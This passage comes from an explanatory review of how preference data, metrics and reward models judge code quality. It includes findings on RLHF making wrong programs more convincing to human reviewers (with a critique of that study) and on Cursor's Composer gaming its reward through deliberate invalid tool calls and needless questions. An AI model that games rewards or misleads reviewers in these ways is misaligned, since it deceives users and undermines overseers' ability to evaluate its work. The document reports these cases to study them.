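*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) measured how much of this happens. After each turn in which an agent changed code, a tool listed the changed functions with a complexity above 6 and prompted the agent to bring them under the limit. A control group got the same instructions at the same points but no measurements. The main outcome was the share of a codebase's complexity, weighted by function length, that lay in functions with a complexity above 10.

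The feedback lowered this share for all four models on two of the three benchmarks. On SlopCodeBench, where agents extend their own programs over several rounds, GPT-6 Luna's share fell from 69.6% to almost nothing. In both groups, the researchers then merged helper functions used only once back into the functions that called them. For three of the models, this left only 8% to 18% of the difference on SlopCodeBench and 3% to 46% on Commit0, where agents rebuild Python libraries.

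Some of the simplification was real. Total branching fell by 14% to 21% for those three models on SlopCodeBench. On Commit0, it fell by 16% for GPT-6 Luna but changed by less than 4% for the other two.

A well-named helper can make code easier to read, so many of the splits may have been worthwhile. The metric can't distinguish a useful split from a pointless one, and the experiment had no human readers. The feedback also had no detectable effect on correctness. Chapados and colleagues expect simpler code to help in projects larger and longer than those in these benchmarks. They question whether clean-code standards that suited human readers also suit language models.

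### How well the metrics predict understanding

The most thorough negative result is in *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, 2019). The researchers showed 63 students and professional developers up to eight Java methods each and asked whether they understood them. Anyone who said yes then answered three questions about the code. The researchers also recorded the time taken. They compared the resulting 444 evaluations with 121 metrics, including cyclomatic complexity, length, comment quality and the reader's experience. None of the metrics captured how well people understood the code. Models that combined several metrics did somewhat better but were still too inaccurate for practical use.

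One of their examples helps explain why. Four lines of Android code create a web client, look up a cookie, log it and attach it to the client. The code is short, has clear names and contains no branches, so its complexity is as low as possible. But a reader who doesn't know the library can't tell whether the cookie lookup might return nothing or cause an error. The difficulty depends on what the reader knows, which is not in the program's text.

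Cognitive complexity has done better. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) combined ten earlier experiments covering 427 code snippets and about 24,000 human evaluations. It averaged the readers' results for each snippet and correlated the averages with the snippets' cognitive complexity scores. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. If higher scores mean harder code, the correlation should be positive for time and for the combined measure, and negative for the others.

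| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Snippets | Correlation with cognitive complexity | Range across experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 9 | 327 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Readers' ratings of ease | 4 | 203 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Correct answers | 6 | 269 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| Time and correctness combined | 6 | 269 | 0.40 | −0.10 to 0.68 |
| Brain activity | 1 | 12 | 0.00 | −0.20 to 0.20 |

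For comparison, Muñoz Barón and colleagues report that among Scalabrino's 121 metrics, the strongest correlation was 0.11 with time and −0.13 with ratings. Those figures come from a single experiment, so they may overstate the advantage of cognitive complexity.

A correlation of 0.54 means that the score accounts for about 29% of the variation in average reading time. Part of that may reflect length, since longer snippets tend to have more branches and take longer to read. The result for correct answers may be weak because readers made up for difficult code by spending more time on it. Most of the snippets were also simple. In nine of the ten experiments, the median cognitive complexity was 4 or less, compared with 6 for `check_pairs`, so the results provide little evidence about the long, tangled functions that developers complain about.

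*Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* (De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro, 2025) suggests that it is easier to predict which of two snippets people will find clearer than to score a single snippet. The study used about 12,500 human measurements of 150 Java snippets. Most of these measurements were readability ratings by students, and the rest came from Scalabrino's experiment. The researchers trained nearly 1,900 classifiers for each kind of prediction and compared them with simple baselines, such as always guessing the most common answer.

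Models that judged one snippet at a time improved on the baseline by at most 33.4% and often did worse than it. Models that compared two snippets improved on it by up to 137.8% on average when predicting the typical reader's judgement, and by up to 74.7% for an individual reader. These percentages are gains over weak baselines, not accuracy rates. De Silva and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the human data, which affects a model less when it only has to learn an order. If they are right, readability suits preference pairs, because people can often agree on which program is clearer even though no score shows that a program is as clear as possible.

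### What ten engineers judged

Yin and colleagues trained their models on pairs ranked by Radon's complexity score and by token length. To check whether these metrics match human judgement, they recruited ten professional software engineers, each with at least five years' experience. They randomly selected 355 solutions to be judged for complexity and 347 for conciseness, all written by their trained models and passing all tests. They paired each solution with the baseline supplied with the task, for a total of 702 comparisons.

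Two engineers independently judged each pair. For complexity, they decided whether the model's solution was mentally less complex than the baseline, and for conciseness, whether it was more concise. The only other answer combined "comparable" and "worse". Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.88. When the engineers disagreed, they discussed the pair until they agreed.

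The metric matched the engineers' decision in 94.6% of the complexity comparisons and 96.0% of the conciseness comparisons. Yin and colleagues conclude that the metrics reliably reflect human preferences. But the engineers preferred the model's solution in 90.1% of the complexity comparisons and 86.2% of the conciseness comparisons, so a metric that always picked the model's solution would have matched their decisions at those rates.

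Kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side answers "better". The complexity metric favoured the model's solution in 91.0% of cases, so

$$p_e = 0.901 \times 0.910 + 0.099 \times 0.090 \approx 0.829 \qquad \kappa \approx \frac{0.946 - 0.829}{1 - 0.829} \approx 0.68$$

For conciseness, the metric's agreement rate was 85.6%, which gives a kappa of about 0.83. Both kappas indicate substantial agreement, though less than the raw percentages suggest, and both are below the 0.88 between the engineers.

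The published percentages also determine the underlying counts:

| Is the model's solution better than the baseline? | Complexity | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|
| Yes for the engineers and the metric | 312 | 291 |
| Yes for the engineers only | 8 | 8 |
| Yes for the metric only | 11 | 6 |
| No for both | 24 | 42 |

The engineers judged 35 solutions to be no simpler than the baseline, and the metric wrongly counted 11 of them, almost a third, as improvements. For conciseness, it wrongly counted 6 of the 48 solutions that were no more concise. These rates are rough because there were so few negative cases, but they are the ones that matter to someone using the metric to filter out bad solutions.

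The engineers judged which program was more concise, which is close to judging which is shorter, so their agreement with a token count is unsurprising. They weren't asked which program they would rather read or maintain, so the study doesn't show whether the metrics track readability. They also compared each solution with only one baseline, of a kind the models had been trained to beat, so the study doesn't test how the metrics rank two simple solutions. All the tasks were programming puzzles, mostly from contests, where a whole program fits on a screen and rarely depends on an unfamiliar library. These conditions are very different from those in Scalabrino's experiment, so the two results don't conflict.

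### Average complexities below the minimum

The complexity data contain a puzzle. Yin and colleagues report these average cyclomatic complexities:

| Programs | Average |
|---|---|
| Chosen programs in the training pairs | 0.55 |
| Rejected programs in the training pairs | 14.31 |
| Baseline solutions for the test tasks | 2.15 |
| Solutions by one of the trained models | 0.63 |

Since no function can score below 1, no average of function scores can be 0.55 or 0.63.

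The likely cause is that Radon scores only functions, methods and classes, the three types of block listed in its *Command-line Usage*. Radon's main analysis function returns a list of these blocks, so the list is empty for a script that defines none. According to Tessl's guide *Cyclomatic Complexity Analysis*, Radon's averaging function returns 0 for an empty list. Adding up the scores would also give 0.

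Other research with Radon has the same blind spot. *Characterizing Bugs and Quality Attributes in Quantum Software* (2025) ran it on 60 Python repositories and extracted only the functions and methods. That matters less for a large project, where most code is in functions. A contest solution is often just a script that reads some input and prints an answer, like this one:

```python
items = input().split()
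found = False
for i in range(len(items)):
    for j in range(i + 1, len(items)):
        if items[i] == items[j]:
            found = True
print(found)
```

The script has two loops and a condition, so its complexity by McCabe's definition is 4. Radon finds no blocks in it and reports an average of 0, while `check_set`, which has no branches, scores 1. A researcher who ranked the two by Radon's scores would choose the nested loops as the simpler program.

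Yin and colleagues don't say how they turned Radon's output into one number per program, so this explanation is an inference. They may instead have used a Radon option that starts the count at 0, in which case an average of 0.55 would mean that the chosen programs had about half a decision each. But Radon starts at 1 by default, so they would have had to change that setting.

If scripts did score 0, at least 45% of the chosen programs must have been scripts, because every program with a function scores at least 1 and the average was 0.55. Among the trained model's solutions, at least 37% must have been scripts.

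Some of the preference pairs would then teach a model to avoid defining functions, whether or not the resulting code has fewer branches. This could explain part of the gain that Yin and colleagues report from fine-tuning for simplicity. They describe the drop from 2.15 for the baselines to 0.63 for the fine-tuned model as a 70.7% reduction in complexity, but that figure doesn't measure how much simpler the code became if the two sets of code contain different shares of scripts.

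Despite this error, the direction of most comparisons is probably right. In the human study, engineers agreed that the model's solution was simpler in 312 of the 323 cases where the metric favoured it. The rejected programs also contain plenty of real branching, with an average score of 14.31. The size of the improvement is still unknown. Putting each script inside a function before measuring it would fix this, because every program would then have the same minimum score of 1.

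## Where preference data on code come from

The label that marks the better program in a preference pair may come from a paid annotator, a developer at work, a later version of the code, a measuring tool or a language model. Each source produces different errors, and a dataset's name often doesn't show which one was used.

### "Human preferences" that tools computed

No person chose between the programs in Yin and colleagues' training pairs, although both versions of their paper mention human preferences in the title. The researchers built the pairs from APPS, a collection of programming problems with tests. The labels came from tests and measuring tools, except for security, where the researchers had inserted the faults themselves. Ten engineers checked two of the metrics, but only afterwards.

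It is fairly safe to assume that people want code to be correct and fast, but these labels don't show how people weigh one property against another. Ranking by instruction count puts a program that runs 1% faster first even if it is twice as long, and no developer was asked whether the extra speed justifies the extra length.

Liu and colleagues are more explicit about where their labels came from. Tools labelled 1,219 of the 1,364 pairs (89%) in their benchmark, CodePrefBench.

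| Category | Pairs | Origin of the programs | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 660 | A human-written solution and a model's failed attempt | Tests |
| Efficiency | 352 | Faster and slower solutions from EvalPerf | Processor instructions |
| Security | 207 | Vulnerable code and GPT-4o's repair of it | Static analysers |
| Developer preference | 145 | Two solutions by the model DeepSeek V2 | Agreement among developers |

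Even if every label is right, the programs in a pair can differ in more than the labelled property. In the correctness pairs, a person always wrote the right program and a model always wrote the wrong one. In the security pairs, the secure program was always a rewrite by GPT-4o. A judge could score well by recognising an author's style, and a model trained on similar pairs could learn the style along with the property. Liu and colleagues removed comments from these programs, which hides part of the difference.

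For the developer-preference category, DeepSeek V2 wrote eight solutions to each task, and the researchers kept the two whose text differed most. Three developers then each picked the solution they would use, or skipped the pair if they saw a tie. The researchers started with 309 tasks and ended up with 145 pairs on which the developers didn't conflict, so the category leaves out the cases that divide developers.

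### What eighteen developers could judge

Liu and colleagues also had their team of 18 developers judge the pairs that tools had labelled, with three developers per pair. Two-thirds of the team had computer science degrees, 95% had more than two years of programming experience, and 43% rated their Python as advanced.

Developers spent an average of 7.8 minutes on each task. Judging correctness took 6.8 minutes, while judging efficiency or security took about 9. Three judgements per task took 23.4 minutes and cost an estimated $6.10 at California's minimum wage. Experienced engineers would cost considerably more. At the minimum wage, human labels for the 9,077 smell pairs of Yin and colleagues would have cost about $55,000.

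The researchers took the majority answer for each pair and gave half a point for a tie. The last column below, calculated from their figures, leaves out the ties.

| Property | Accuracy, ties counting half | Ties | Accuracy on the remaining pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 84.9% | about 19% | about 93% |
| Efficiency | 74.9% | about 11% | about 78% |
| Security | 59.7% | 73.9% | about 87% |

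The developers called 73.9% of the security pairs equally secure. Those ties contributed 37 of the 59.7 points, and the other 22.7 came from the remaining 26.1% of the pairs. When the developers saw a difference in security, they were usually right. They nearly always judged one piece of code in a pair to be more efficient, and more than a fifth of those choices were wrong.

If annotators may declare a tie, a security dataset loses most of its pairs, and if they must choose, many of the labels will be guesses. Removing low-confidence answers wouldn't have helped, because the developers reported no low-confidence answers in any category. Some of the ties may have been correct, since GPT-4o's repair only had to pass an analyser's checks.

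Judgements vary more when the question is open. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) measured agreement between people judging answers from general AI assistants, using a form of kappa that gives large disagreements more weight. Agreement was 0.268 in one dataset, where four people judged each pair, and 0.389 in another, with three to five judges per pair. The engineers who checked Yin and colleagues' metrics reached 0.88, on different material and a different scale, but they also had a much narrower question to answer.

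Researchers continue to collect broader judgements. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) is an open dataset of human-annotated preferences across diverse tasks and languages.

### Approval without correctness

Many AI companies train their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate answers, and a reward model learns to predict their judgements. The language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores higher. If people approve of some wrong programs, this training may make wrong programs more convincing.

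Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on APPS with a version of DeepSeek-Coder. They didn't have enough human ratings of code to train a reward model. People in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers instead gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, and 0 to the rest. This reward correlated with human ratings at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between one person's ratings and another's.

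Ten students with Python experience then judged programs that the model had written before and after this training. They had ten minutes per program, could run it on tests of their own, and earned the most money for confident correct answers. Their approval rate was 14.3 percentage points higher for the programs written after training, although correctness had barely improved. On problems that both versions of the model got wrong, the students approved 29.6% of the programs from before training and 47.9% of those from after it.

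The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity, which made them harder to read. Some also passed every test a student tried. When Wen and colleagues used the full test suite as the reward, correctness improved and the remaining incorrect programs misled people far less often.

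In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the experiment, concentrating on its other half, in which a model answered questions about long stories. The training software had cut the stories so short that most questions were unanswerable. After they fixed this and made other changes, including switching to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the misleading behaviour they had reproduced disappeared.

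Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the programming experiment, but they found a milder form of the same fault in it. The software had cut short roughly 30% of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. A tight limit encourages dense code, so it may explain part of the loss of readability. The students did approve more wrong programs, but the effect may differ in size in a properly built system. Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

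Reviewers miss faults even when no training has made them harder to see. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that comments on problems in code. To measure how many bugs reviewers find, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe each one. Other contractors then reviewed the programs without knowing where the bugs were.

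These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on a review. They still found far fewer of the inserted bugs than either CriticGPT or ordinary ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to shorter reviews, then to unfamiliar libraries and difficult bugs.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could edit or delete, wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews contained fewer imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own reviews, but more than those of unaided contractors.

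The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first annotator had rated flawless, most of which weren't about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second annotators who saw answers rated flawless without a critique gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours CriticGPT, because the 24% figure covers only answers it had flagged.

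The programs in these experiments were short, and inserted bugs differ from the mistakes models make on their own. OpenAI didn't test whether training on assisted reviews produces a better code model. McAleese and colleagues warn that a critic could introduce its own consistent biases, which training might reinforce.

### What developers accept and keep

Code editors can collect far more judgements than any team of annotators, because every suggestion gets some response. Augment, which makes a coding assistant, gave an early account of this approach in *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors* (Dong, 2024). It reported that learning from developers' behaviour improved its completions as much as doubling the model's size would have.

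Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), explain how the code editor Cursor does it. Its Tab model handles over 400 million requests a day. It predicts a developer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the developer accepts by pressing the Tab key. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the developer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

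$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Showing a suggestion therefore benefits the model only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The method needs users' responses to the current model's suggestions, so Cursor releases an updated version and collects new data every 1.5 to 2 hours.

The developer accepts or rejects a single suggestion, so the data don't compare two programs as preference pairs do. A rejection is also hard to interpret. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of the method, in which the software records a rejection if the developer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. It would therefore record a rejection if the developer stopped to answer the phone, even if the suggestion was good.

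Developers also often change or delete code after accepting it. According to *The road to better completions*, GitHub originally optimised its Copilot assistant for the highest possible acceptance rate, but later concluded that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also measures how many accepted characters remain in the code, and reports that this number rose by 20% with its newer model.

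A higher acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean that developers accept more suggestions. Cursor and GitHub have both published changes in the number of suggestions shown and the share accepted. Multiplying the two gives the change in the number accepted, assuming both companies calculate the share from the suggestions shown.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Suggestions accepted (calculated) |
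|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, 2025 | −21% | +28% | about +1% |
| GitHub next edit suggestions, April 2025 | +17.9% | +10.0% | about +30% |
| GitHub next edit suggestions, May 2025 | −18.8% | +23.2% | about 0% |
| GitHub next edit suggestions, November 2025 | −24.5% | +26.5% | about −4% |

In three of the four releases, developers accepted about as many suggestions as before, or slightly fewer. They had fewer unwanted ones to dismiss, which is a useful improvement but isn't evidence that the accepted code got better.

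Cursor has since applied the method to Composer, an agent that edits whole projects. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects users' responses, turns them into rewards, updates the model, tests it for regressions and releases it. In a comparison with the previous version, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

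The model also learned to raise its reward in two ways that did not help users. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, so the model began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad outcomes. Part of the reward also depended on the model's edits, so asking the user a question carried no risk. The model asked more questions and made fewer edits until engineers noticed the falling edit rate and changed the reward.

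The Composer team argues that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark, and that raising the reward must improve the model if the reward captures what users want. In these two cases a higher reward did not improve the model, though at least the second problem showed up in the usage figures. A security hole might not, because Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of an edit, while a vulnerability can go unnoticed for months. The developers who compared programs for CodePrefBench saw no difference in most security pairs, even with the two programs side by side.

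In addition to using user feedback, Cursor created tasks for the later Composer 2.5 by removing a feature from a codebase and having the model rebuild it. The project's tests determined the reward.

### Commits and editing sessions

A commit is a saved set of changes to a project, usually with a short message explaining them. Since developers mostly change code to improve it, researchers can treat the code after a commit as the chosen program and the code before it as the rejected one. Liu and colleagues made part of their training data this way, using a language model to discard unclear changes.

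Developers also change code because its task has changed. Suppose a project replaces `check_set` with `check_pairs` because its lists now contain other lists, which `check_set` can't handle. The change improves that project, but if the preference pair describes the task only as finding duplicates in a list, a model trained on it learns to prefer the slower, more complex program. Some commits also introduce bugs, which become part of the chosen program.

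Finished changes also show little about how developers work. GitHub first trained its next-edit model on pull requests, sets of changes that a developer submits for review. That model tended not to edit unfinished code and performed worse than a general model without the extra training. Pull requests leave out the order of the edits and the attempts that developers abandoned. They also contain almost no examples where the right action is to leave the code alone.

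GitHub then recorded editing sessions by volunteers inside the company. A small, carefully selected dataset produced better models than a larger, less selective one, and the first model trained on these sessions outperformed the general models. Recorded sessions only show a model what good edits look like, so GitHub added reinforcement learning to teach it which edits are bad. A large reasoning model grades the suggestions against written criteria, which the company regularly revises as it finds new kinds of unhelpful edits.

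### Scores from a language model

A language model can judge any program without running it, at much lower cost than a person. *CodeUltraFeedback* (Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues, 2024) collected 10,000 programming instructions and assigned each to one of five preferences: instruction following, explanation, complexity and efficiency, readability, or style. Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 14, answered each instruction. GPT-3.5 then scored the four answers from 1 to 5 on the assigned preference and explained the scores. For training, the highest-scoring answer was used as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring answer as the rejected one.

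GPT-3.5 scored the code's efficiency without running it, so those scores don't measure actual speed. Its readability scores depend heavily on comments, because it was told to rate how far comments and documentation help a reader and to give the top score only when they are comprehensive. A model can therefore raise its score by adding comments without making the code clearer. GitHub had a similar problem when an early version of its reinforcement learning favoured longer completions. The model wrote too many comments until the company added a penalty.

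GPT-3.5 was one of the 14 models, so it also judged its own answers. They averaged 3.69, behind GPT-4's 3.98 but well ahead of the best open model's 3.39. GPT-3.5's answers may have been better than the open models', but Liu and colleagues cite research showing that language models tend to favour their own output.

To check the judges, two of the paper's authors scored 20 answers for each preference on a scale from 1 to 10, counting scores up to two points apart as agreement. On readability, GPT-3.5's kappa with the two authors was 0.83 and 0.91, compared with 0.48 and 0.43 for GPT-4. On instruction following, GPT-3.5's kappa was 0.29 and 0.32, while the two authors' kappa with each other was 0.57. These figures are rough because the sample was small and the tolerance wide.

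Weyssow and colleagues then trained a small model, CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained it to reproduce example answers written by GPT-4. Direct preference optimization (DPO) used the pairs that GPT-3.5 had labelled to make the chosen answers more likely relative to the rejected ones. Two judges scored the trained models' answers out of 10, using GPT-4's answers as a reference.

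| Training | Score from GPT-3.5 | Score from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.46 | 4.72 |
| SFT | 5.83 | 5.84 |
| DPO | 6.79 | 5.08 |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.08 | 5.85 |

The trained model also passed more of HumanEval's tests than the original model, so training did more than fit it to one judge's preferences. But adding DPO after SFT raised the score by 1.25 points with GPT-3.5 as judge, which had also labelled the preference pairs, and by only 0.01 points with GPT-4 as judge.

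## Models that predict which code is better

Weyssow and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as a judge without training it for this. Researchers can also train a model on preference pairs so that it learns to judge programs nobody has compared.

Where good tests exist, running them checks correctness better than any prediction. But most code in real projects depends on other code, as Paul and colleagues point out, and compilers for Rust, Go and Swift work on whole modules, so a short piece often can't run by itself. Liu and colleagues note that some programs also need particular hardware or exact software versions. Even when tests can run, they show little about whether code is readable or secure.

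Scoring programs with a trained model can also be faster than testing them. *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the two as ways of choosing the best of eight programs. Writing and running eight tests per problem took 3.20 seconds. Scoring with the model took 0.31 seconds, and the chosen programs were about as good.

### Turning comparisons into scores

A reward model gives scores, but preference pairs contain only choices, so training needs a rule that connects the two. Most reward models for code use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If programs A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that A is the better one is

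$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If a reward model gives `check_set` a score of 2.0 and `check_pairs` a score of 0.5, the difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that `check_set` is better is σ(1.5), or about 0.82.

Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labelled choice. The loss is 0.20 if the labelled choice is `check_set` and 1.70 if it is `check_pairs`, so the correction is much stronger in the second case.

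The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to both would leave it at 0.82. The scale has no fixed zero and no maximum, so a score can't show that a program is the best possible, even for a property such as correctness, where the best solution can be checked.

### Scores, choices and written verdicts

A scalar reward model scores each program separately, so ranking 40 programs takes 40 runs. A pairwise judge reads two programs together and picks one. It can compare them detail by detail, but comparing every pair among 40 programs takes 780 runs. The results may be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. A pairwise judge may also favour whichever program comes first, so Liu and colleagues trained their judges on every pair in both orders.

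Other judges write an explanation before giving a verdict. People can check the reasoning, but writing it takes time, and grading programs one by one on a coarse scale produces many ties. Paul and colleagues tested one such judge, the 72-billion-parameter LMUnit, on pairs of programs that differ in memory use. It gave the better program the higher grade in only 6.9% of pairs. Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time, so LMUnit probably gave both programs the same grade in most pairs, which counted as failures.

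In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained models to pick the one fully correct program from a list of two to five, so ties couldn't occur. Writing out reasoning before answering helped small models little, but was essential for good results at 14 billion parameters.

### Judges trained on test results

Tests are the easiest source of labels for a judge of correctness. To get labels for AceCodeRM, *ACECODER* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used one language model to write about 20 tests for each problem and another to write a solution, then deleted every test that the solution failed. This removes many bad tests, but also any good test that exposes a mistake in the solution.

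They then sampled programs and made about 300,000 pairs. The chosen program in each pair had to pass more than 80% of the tests. The rejected one had to pass some tests, but its pass rate had to be more than 40 percentage points lower. Some chosen programs were therefore wrong, since they failed at least one test.

The 7-billion-parameter version of AceCodeRM raised Llama-3.1-8B's average benchmark score from 40.9% for a single answer to 49.3% by picking the best of 64 answers. Perfect selection would have reached 72.3%, so AceCodeRM achieved about a quarter of the possible gain.

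Zhu and colleagues used a stricter rule for their reward model, CodeScaler. The chosen program in each training pair had to pass every test, and the contest problems came from a collection with verified tests. CodeScaler gave the correct program the higher score in 87.9% of pairs. When it scored groups of attempts at the same problem, the top-scoring program was correct 79.8% of the time. Its accuracy may be lower on other programs, because the ones in this evaluation came from the same model and problem collection as the training pairs.

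Each of CodeScaler's training pairs contains a correct program and an incorrect one. The pairs have no information about which of two correct programs should score higher, but the model will still score them differently.

### CodeFavor: pairs from revised code

To learn to judge efficiency or security, a model needs pairs of programs that differ in those properties. Liu and colleagues, who built the benchmark CodePrefBench, also developed CodeFavor, a method of training models to judge which of two programs is better. It makes these pairs in two ways, neither of which involves running the programs.

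The first recipe, Commit-Instruct, began with 22,469 Python commits. A critic model, Llama-3-70B, explained each change and decided whether it clearly improved the code. If so, the critic created a task and rewrote both versions as answers to it, which produced 20,641 pairs. The critic accepted a commit that replaced file types written out as text, such as `'image/png'`, with named constants, judging the new code easier to maintain. It rejected a commit that let a program keep running when an optional package was missing, judging the change too minor.

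In the other recipe, Critic-Evol, the much smaller Llama-3-8B drafted answers to 50,661 programming instructions. The critic left 17.9% of the drafts unchanged and revised the rest, giving 41,595 pairs with the draft as the rejected program and the revision as the chosen one. If the critic introduced a bug, the pair trains the model to prefer the buggy revision.

The prompt for a CodeFavor judge contains the task, both programs and a criterion in ordinary language, such as "The code should be concise and efficient." One type of judge answers with a single letter, A or B, and another writes feedback first. The criterion matters most for security. When Liu and colleagues left it out, accuracy on the security pairs fell from 95.2% to 82.6% for one judge and from 91.8% to 73.9% for another.

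These are some of the results on CodePrefBench, in per cent:

| Judge | Correctness | Efficiency | Security | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo (12B) before training | 51.4 | 69.7 | 82.9 | 68.0 |
| The same with CodeFavor, single letter | 58.0 | 76.1 | 96.6 | 76.9 |
| The same with CodeFavor, written feedback | 58.8 | 77.8 | 96.6 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3-70B, the critic | 55.7 | 76.0 | 96.6 | 76.1 |
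| Llama-3.1-405B | 68.9 | 78.3 | 99.0 | 82.2 |

The trained 12B judges did slightly better than the critic that had labelled their data, and the single-letter version cost 34 times less to run. The judges were still poor at assessing correctness, with an accuracy of 58% to 59%, compared with 50% for guessing and 84.9% for the developers. All these models date from 2024, so current ones may do much better.

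The largest improvement Liu and colleagues report is 28.8%, for Gemma-2-9B, whose average rose from 60.1% to 77.4%. Before training, Gemma chose neither option in about 95% of the security pairs, and each of those pairs counted as half a point. Security accounts for 14.6 of the 17.3 points gained, so most of the improvement came from getting the model to choose.

Models and people made different mistakes about correctness. One task was to extend a text into the shortest possible palindrome, and the two programs differed only in search direction. The developers chose correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly claimed that the correct program could miss the longest palindrome at the end of the text. Another task was to count certain lower-case letters. All three developers overlooked the words "lower-case", but none of the models did.

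The judges were also less accurate on correctness when Liu and colleagues left comments in the test programs. Accuracy fell from 63.0% to 59.1% for one judge and from 59.5% to 53.3% for another, with little change on efficiency or security. Liu and colleagues suggest that comments can make faulty code look right. In these pairs a language model always wrote the wrong program, so if models also write more comments than people do, comments would favour the wrong program.

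Training on commented code didn't solve the problem. One judge's accuracy on correctness fell further, to 52.1%. The other's rose slightly, to 60.5%, but its accuracy on security dropped from 91.8% to 79.2%.

### Themis: five criteria and eight languages

In May 2026 Paul and colleagues released Themis-RM, a set of scalar reward models with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters. They cover correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security in C, C#, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Ruby. The training set has more than 350,000 pairs, of which 126,586 come from commits on GitHub. The team collected the commits in five steps:

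1. A database query found commits that changed a single file in an openly licensed project.
2. Search terms such as "memory leak", "dead code" and "sql injection" found examples for each criterion. The team used these to train classifiers that found more.
3. The team kept commits that belonged to a merged pull request and that nobody had later reversed.
4. Several language models rated how far each change improved the code on its criterion. The team kept changes with a single clear purpose on which the models agreed.
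5. A language model wrote a task description that either version of the code could plausibly answer.

Another 77,153 pairs came from a code-search dataset, with a plausible but wrong search result as the rejected program. A language model inserted bugs into existing solutions for 54,969 pairs. Most of the rest were machine-written security repairs, or contest solutions that differed in correctness, speed or memory use.

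During training, 65% of the examples came with an instruction that named one criterion. A further 20% listed all of them, and 15% had no criterion. The loss for a pair with chosen score r_c and rejected score r_r is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r) \;-\; \lambda \log p(y_c) \;+\; \mu\,(r_c + r_r)^2$$

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss. The other two are regularisers, extra terms that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely or in unwanted ways. In the middle term, p(y_c) is the probability that the model would write the chosen program. Keeping this probability high helps preserve the model's general knowledge of code while it learns to score.

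The last term keeps the two scores centred on zero. With μ at 0.001, the value in the main training stage, scores of 1 and −1 add nothing to the loss, while scores of 102 and 100 add about 41, although the gap is 2 in both cases. Paul and colleagues print this term with the opposite sign, which is presumably a mistake because it would reward scores for moving away from zero. The weight λ was 0.25. Without the two regularisers, the overall accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 89.8% to 87.2%.

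Paul and colleagues tested Themis-RM and dozens of other judges on about 8,900 pairs. The table shows the accuracy of a few of these judges in per cent.

| Reward model | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themis-RM-32B | 94.3 | 85.0 | 95.2 | 87.6 | 94.6 |
| Themis-RM-0.6B | 77.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 87.7 | 67.1 | 77.2 | 75.5 | 78.3 |
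| CodeScaler-8B | 87.4 | 61.3 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.3 |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 82.5 | 55.5 | 60.6 | 59.4 | 57.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 79.9 | 55.9 | 57.1 | 57.4 | 55.3 |

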